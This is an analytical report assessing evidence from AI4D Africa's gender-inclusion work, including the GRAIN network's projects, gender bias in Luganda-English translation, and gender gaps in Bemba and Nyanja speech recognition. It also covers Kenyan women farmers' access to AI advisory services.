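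In *An integrated approach to gender equality, diversity, and inclusion*, Ozor, Nwakaire and colleagues (2025) later looked back at the Nigerian and Ugandan projects and found that small groups of women and people with disabilities had become more confident and willing to use AI tools. That is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that the tools raised farmers' incomes. Salifu, Nwakaire and two members of Gender at Work co-wrote the study, so they were partly judging their own work.

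The Frontiers article covers two other AI4AFS projects that raise similar doubts. In Kenya, women made up half of the core team behind a tomato pest warning tool but only 36% of the farmers surveyed. The tool sends alerts to smartphones, which most rural women there lack. A crop disease app in Ghana seems better suited to its users. It gives spoken advice in Twi, and users can get help from kiosks meant to be run by women and people with disabilities. Farmers reported losing 15% less of their crops, but again there is no separate figure for women. The article relies mainly on interviews with the projects' lead researchers, who had an interest in describing them as successful.

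### What personal accounts can reveal

The participants' accounts have a similar weakness, because they came out of a workshop that the programme ran. In one prompt, the writing coach asked participants for something they understood at the end that they hadn't known at the start. This encourages participants to describe progress, and most of the published accounts do. The coach also asked what had not worked.

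The facilitators reply that numbers don't measure what matters most. One of them, Lucía Mesa Vélez, argues that the quality of participation matters more than the quantity, and Salifu's account supports this. Salifu saw little meaning in AI4AFS's request that grantees report how many women farmers took part at each stage. When she led a discussion with farmers in Uganda, she learned that their top priority was soil analysis, but the project had built a tool to detect cassava disease. An attendance count would have recorded those farmers as included without showing that the tool didn't meet their main need.

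That is a good reason to collect such accounts. The most credible parts are the admissions that reflect badly on the writers' own projects, like this mismatch or Monko's remark that gender work fell to her. Praise for the Journey deserves more caution. Even frank accounts can't show how many researchers changed their practice. Finding that out would require comparing the datasets and designs of teams with and without the support.

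### Support in the second phase

The FCDO found that researchers most want training with "direct, technical relevance" to their work, whereas this method is built on personal reflection. What researchers prefer isn't necessarily what works best, and the facilitators would say that a technical checklist lets scientists avoid questioning their assumptions. But Oseku's insight about miscarriage data came from applying a general idea to a particular model, and mentors who understand both could probably help more teams do that.

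The new support partly addresses this. AI4D describes a project, led by David Kelleher of Gender at Work and Lorena Fuentes, that mentors innovators, trains future trainers and conducts joint research with grantees. Separately, ACTS is mentoring 13 African innovators on responsible AI, using tools such as an audit developed by the German development agency GIZ. The FCDO plans to offer a shorter version to the university labs.

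AI4AFS has also begun a second phase. In ATPS's *Transforming Agriculture in Africa with Responsible and Inclusive AI Innovations*, the network commits to assessing how its existing tools affect different groups and expanding the ones that meet its inclusion principles. If it publishes separate results for women and men, these could fill the biggest gap in the evidence on the pepper project.

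## What studies of gender bias in African AI systems and data found

AI4D Africa studied gender bias in AI systems and data mainly through GRAIN, the Gender and Responsible AI Network, which has published few results. Most of the evidence on gender bias in African AI comes from a translation study that AI4D partly funded outside GRAIN and from researchers with other funders.

### GRAIN and its nine projects

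After the 2021 call for a coordinating hub, the programme chose a consortium of four organisations led by Initiative Prospective Agricole et Rurale (IPAR) in Senegal. The other members are Sunbird AI, the Centre for the Study of the Economies of Africa and WeRobotics. AI4D Africa's *Introducing the New AI Hub for Gender and Inclusion Innovation Research* (2022) says the network's projects would "develop, deploy, test and seek to scale" African AI innovations.

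AI4D Africa's *AI for Gender Equality and Inclusion Innovation Research Network* lists IPAR's grant as CAD 1,225,700, while IDRC lists it as CAD 973,564. IDRC marks the project as completed, so its lower figure may be the final amount. If the hub passed on only the required 55%, the nine projects received an average of about CAD 60,000 to 75,000 each. That would pay for a modest study, but hardly for building and deploying an AI system.

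The projects' stated aims reflect those budgets.

| Type | Lead institution | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems and models | Makerere University, Uganda | Study gender bias in speech recognition and write guidelines to reduce it |
| AI systems and models | Debre Markos, Ethiopia | Build a translation prototype for English, Amharic, Ge'ez and Awign that detects and reduces gender bias |
| AI systems and models | Dedan Kimathi University of Technology, Kenya | Use machine learning to analyse gender inequality in science and engineering courses |
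| Women's access to AI | Core23lab, Democratic Republic of Congo | Study gender gaps and power in AI in six East African countries |
| Women's access to AI | Center for Africa Epistemic Justice, Kenya | Study whether AI for farming includes women in the informal food trade |
| Women's access to AI | Data Economy Policy Hub, South Africa | Study AI for reducing food waste, with attention to women |
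| Women's access to AI | Kwara State University, Nigeria | Recommend ways for women farmers to use AI against erratic weather |
| Literature reviews | Summit University, Nigeria | Review AI techniques and gender in fish farming |
| Literature reviews | American College of Technology, Ethiopia | Review the place of African languages in AI |

Of the nine projects, only the Makerere and Debre Markos projects planned to look for bias in an AI system. The Dedan Kimathi project would build a model, but would use it to study inequality among students. AI4D Africa's page lists no results for any of the nine.

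IDRC and the FCDO are funding a second phase. IDRC's *Gender and Responsible AI Network (GRAIN) scaling hub* describes a 24-month, CAD 1,004,500 project to write guidelines, support promising tools and evaluate what it takes to expand them. IDRC's reason is that the field needs to "go beyond ideas and prototypes". Most of the first nine projects set out to produce studies and recommendations, so the hub will probably have to find many of its tools elsewhere.

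### Translating from a language without "he" or "she"

More than six million people speak Luganda, mainly in central Uganda. Its pronouns carry no gender, so anyone translating a Luganda sentence about a doctor into English must choose "he" or "she" or find a wording that avoids both. A human translator can look for clues in the context, but a translation model tends to produce whatever was most common in its training text.

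In *Gender Bias Evaluation in Luganda-English Machine Translation* (2022), Wairagala, Mukiibi and colleagues at Makerere tried to measure how often this happens. AI4D's African Language Program and a Lacuna grant for language technology funded the study, which AI4D lists among its research outputs. Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende, who leads Makerere's GRAIN project, is a co-author, but the paper doesn't credit GRAIN.

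The researchers assembled 68,000 pairs of English and Luganda sentences. Of these, 31,000 came from the Bible, 21,000 from news articles and 15,000 from sentences the team wrote and linguists translated. The team used the remaining 1,000, which contained gendered English words, to test for bias. "He", "his" and "him" were the most common pronouns on the English side, as expected given that nearly half the sentences came from the Bible.

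The team then trained Marian, an existing translation model, further on this text. Translating from Luganda to English, it scored 24.6 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. That is good enough to convey the gist of many sentences, though the model struggled with single words such as dates and days of the week.

Wairagala and colleagues first measured bias using word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers, so a researcher can check whether "career" is closer to male words and "family" to female ones. They found both associations in the model's translations. They built the embeddings in two ways and scored each version on four tests, where a higher score means more bias. The first version scored 0.268 and the second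 0.131 on one test, but they scored 0.24 and 0.594 on another. Each version scored as more biased on two of the four tests. Both used the same translations, so the disagreement comes from the method, not the translator. A thousand sentences is also very little text for building embeddings, so these scores deserve little weight.

The second measure, the Translation Gender Bias Index, is easier to interpret. It uses the shares of translations that come out feminine (*p*<sub>w</sub>), masculine (*p*<sub>m</sub>) and neutral (*p*<sub>n</sub>):

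index = √(*p*<sub>w</sub> × *p*<sub>m</sub> + *p*<sub>n</sub>)

Suppose a system translates ten sentences, using "she" once, "he" six times and neutral wording three times. The index is √(0.1 × 0.6 + 0.3) = √0.36 = 0.6. Ten neutral translations would score 1, the maximum, and ten with "he" would score 0. A system that never uses neutral wording can score at most 0.5, by using "he" and "she" equally often. Using "she" six times and "he" once would also score 0.6, so the index doesn't show which pronoun the system uses more often.

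For sentences about occupations, the results were as follows, with the masculine share calculated from the other two.

| System | Feminine | Masculine | Neutral | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makerere's model | 4.9% | 60.6% | 34.5% | 0.61 |
| Google Translate | 0.6% | 52.0% | 47.4% | 0.69 |

Across seven types of sentence, Makerere's model averaged 0.60 on the index and Google Translate averaged 0.67. Google's system looks fairer because it avoided gender more often. But when it did assign a gender in occupation sentences, it produced about 80 masculine translations for every feminine one, compared with about 12 for Makerere's model. Those ratios are a better guide than the index to whether a system translates women doctors as men. Wairagala and colleagues describe both systems as biased "towards the female stereotype", which is hard to reconcile with how rarely either produced a feminine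 translation.

Luganda speakers also checked 100 of the translations. They found that the model tended to refer to engineers as men and to nurses and secretaries as women, but the study doesn't give a count. In one example, the model translated *musawo*, a Luganda word for both doctors and nurses, as "nurse" with "she" in one sentence and as "doctor" with "he" in another.

The team tried to fix the problem with a dataset that represented both genders, but this cut the BLEU score roughly in half, to 12.7. They concluded that offering users every gendered version of a sentence would be better.

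Others have since developed that idea. In *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English*, Rarrick, Naik and colleagues (2023) published human translations from Turkish, Hungarian, Finnish and Persian with feminine, masculine and neutral variants, and used them to test a tool that changes the gender in a translation. In *MiTTenS*, Robinson, Kudugunta and colleagues at Google (2024) tested translation systems and general-purpose AI models on 26 languages. Every system and model mistranslated gender, even in languages with plenty of training data. The problem therefore persisted after the 2022 systems, but we can't tell from the four-year-old Luganda scores how current tools handle that language.

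No results from the Amharic, Ge'ez and Awign project appear to be public. In the most relevant later work on Ethiopian languages, *Evaluating Machine Translation Datasets for Low-Web Data Languages*, Nigatu, Mamo and colleagues (2026) examined translation data for Amharic, Afan Oromo and Tigrinya. They found far more male than female names and far more masculine than feminine verbs. Harmful depictions of women were most prominent in the language with the most data, so collecting more text won't necessarily help and may make things worse. The abstract credits neither GRAIN nor AI4D.

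### How to measure bias in speech recognition

Speech recognition matters for many of the programme's users, since a farmer who can't read may still be able to ask a question aloud. The usual measure of its accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number the person spoke.

Suppose a woman and a man each read the same 200 words aloud, and a speech recognition system makes 30 errors with her and 20 with him. The error rates are 15% and 10%, a gap of five percentage points, and she has to correct 50% more errors than he does. If they had read different texts, some of the gap might be because hers was harder.

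Some studies count wrong characters instead of wrong words. One wrong letter in a sentence of five words and 30 characters gives a word error rate of 20% but a character error rate of about 3%. The two rates therefore can't be compared with each other, but either can show which group a system serves better.

Researchers have often expected speech recognition to work better for men. Mozilla Foundation's *Corpus Development of Kiswahili Speech Recognition Test and Evaluation sets* (2022) cites research showing that it is more accurate for men than for women, and for under-30s than for older people. In *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) found gender gaps in two widely used multilingual recognisers tested on 19 languages. But in *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023), the study behind Meta's speech model MMS, the direction of the gap varied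 by language.

### What came out of Makerere's speech project

Makerere's GRAIN project planned a scoping study of gender bias, guidelines for collecting fairer speech data, and rules for governing the resulting models. In October 2025, Nakatumba-Nabende and three colleagues published a systematic review of bias in speech recognition for African languages in *ACM Computing Surveys*. The review fits the plan for a scoping study, but there is no clear public record that GRAIN paid for it. The guidelines and governance rules don't appear to be public.

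*A Gender-Balanced and Region-Diverse Luganda Speech Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Kagumire, 2025) came out two months later and seems to be a product of the project. Kagumire works at Makerere and co-wrote the review with Nakatumba-Nabende. The dataset contains recordings from four regions of Uganda and represents women and men equally in every age group within each region.

However, the dataset's public record doesn't name GRAIN or any other funder, and Makerere had other money for similar work. Gates Foundation's *Makerere University College of Computing and Information Sciences* (2024) records a grant of $249,400 for a benchmark dataset and guidelines on speech recognition in African languages. The grant began in March 2024 and ran for 18 months, ending shortly before the dataset appeared. GRAIN may have contributed, but this evidence isn't enough to credit the programme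 with the dataset.

### Men do better in Bemba, women in Nyanja

The most careful published comparison of women's and men's speech in African languages has no connection to AI4D. *AfriBED* (Sikasote, Suleman and Buys, 2026) uses recordings of students at the University of Zambia reading sentences in Bemba and Nyanja, two languages widely spoken in Zambia. The Hasso Plattner Institute, South Africa's National Research Foundation and the Telkom Centre of Excellence funded the work.

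The team had 1,000 English sentences translated into each language. Women and men, and native and non-native speakers, read the same sentences, so no group had harder text. The datasets contain about nine hours of Bemba from 80 people and 18.5 hours of Nyanja from 127. The researchers then trained four speech models further on existing recordings in each language and tested them.

All four models recognised men's speech better in Bemba and women's speech better in Nyanja. The table gives character error rates for the larger version of SSA-HuBERT, a model built for African languages.

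| Speakers | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Bemba, native | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| Bemba, non-native | 18.3% | 19.9% |
| Bemba, all | 16.7% | 17.2% |
| Nyanja, native | 24.9% | 24.7% |
| Nyanja, non-native | 54.6% | 39.7% |
| Nyanja, all | 37.5% | 29.4% |

The Bemba gap is tiny, and with only 26 women in the sample, replacing a few speakers might have reversed it. The Nyanja gap is much larger, at eight points, but it almost vanishes among native speakers. Nearly all of it comes from non-native men, whose speech the model recognized very poorly. Non-native speakers also made 41% of the men's recordings but only 32% of the women's. With equal shares, the gap would shrink to about five points.

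Sikasote and colleagues suggest that background noise may explain the high error rates in Nyanja, because its recordings contain 1.5 hours without speech, compared with 45 minutes in Bemba. But the Nyanja set is twice as long, so the proportion without speech is about 8% in both. Being a non-native speaker mattered far more than gender in this test. The speakers were students aged 18 to 25 reading prepared sentences, so the results may not hold for older farmers speaking in their own words.

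The same researchers had already tested whether the training data cause the gap. In *Investigating the Impact of Multilingual Pre-trained Speech Models on Gender Bias*, Sikasote, Suleman and Buys trained MMS on recordings of men only, women only and balanced mixtures of both, in Bemba, Nyanja and Swahili. In Nyanja, every version had a lower word error rate for women, including the one trained only on men. The Swahili versions also recognised women better, and balanced data produced relatively large gaps. In Bemba, the pattern differed between the two test sets. The researchers name no funder in their presentation of the work.

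They also trained MMS and Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on different amounts of gender-balanced data and found no relationship between the amount of data and the size of the gap. They attribute this to bias carried over from the huge multilingual collection of speech on which developers first trained each model. The experiments covered only three languages and two families of models, but they cast doubt on the idea, central to Makerere's project, that fairer data collection will produce fairer recognisers. A balanced dataset like the Luganda one may be more useful for testing models than for correcting them.

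Bias in speech recognition does not always run against women, and a developer who assumed it did could widen the existing gap in a Nyanja system. The evidence on translation points more consistently to bias against women, because the Luganda systems defaulted heavily to "he" and the Ethiopian datasets overrepresent men. Developers need to test each language and task separately. They also need to compare groups within each gender, since an average for all men would have hidden how well the model recognized the speech of native Nyanja speakers among them.

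### Whether women can use the tools

Even a recogniser that works perfectly for women doesn't help those who never get to use it. GRAIN's project on the *mama mboga*, the women who sell vegetables in Kenya's informal markets, was meant to address this lack of access. Angella Ndaka's team planned three scoping studies on women's part in designing AI for farming, adopting it and learning the skills to use it. No sample size or findings appear to be public.

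A related paper by Ndaka, Ratemo and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Onto-norms and Gender Equality* (2025), argues that hidden gender norms shape how AI systems include or misrepresent African women. It proposes a framework for respecting what women intended when they shared their data. The abstract doesn't report a survey of food traders or credit GRAIN.

Some evidence on Kenyan farmers comes from a project with a different funder. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) describes an initiative that the Gates Foundation funded and the German agency GIZ ran with support from CLEAR Global. Its partners built early versions of AI advice services for Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Kenya has a clear need for such services because it has fewer than one extension agent, government or other, for every 1,000 farmers.

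The research company 60 Decibels surveyed more than 800 smallholders who had used the services, 38% of them women. It asked how likely they were to recommend the service and calculated a net promoter score, which is the percentage of enthusiastic users minus the percentage of dissatisfied ones. Women gave the services a higher score than men did. In interviews, farmers often said that they passed the advice on to others and encouraged them to try the service, so the advice may also have reached people who hadn't used the service.

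This is encouraging, but a survey of users leaves out women who had no suitable phone or had never heard of the service. Their absence may well explain why women made up only 38% of the sample. A high score also shows that women liked the advice, not that it was correct or raised their incomes.

CGIAR, an international agricultural research partnership, reports that digital advice still serves many women farmers in Kenya poorly. During 2025, its researchers worked with iShamba, a Kenyan advice service, to identify bias in such systems and then refine a model based on GPT-5 that takes gender, language and culture into account. The work was part of CGIAR's AICCRA project, not AI4D. It came closer to GRAIN's original aims than GRAIN's own published work did, because the team looked for bias in a service that farmers already used and then tried to correct it.
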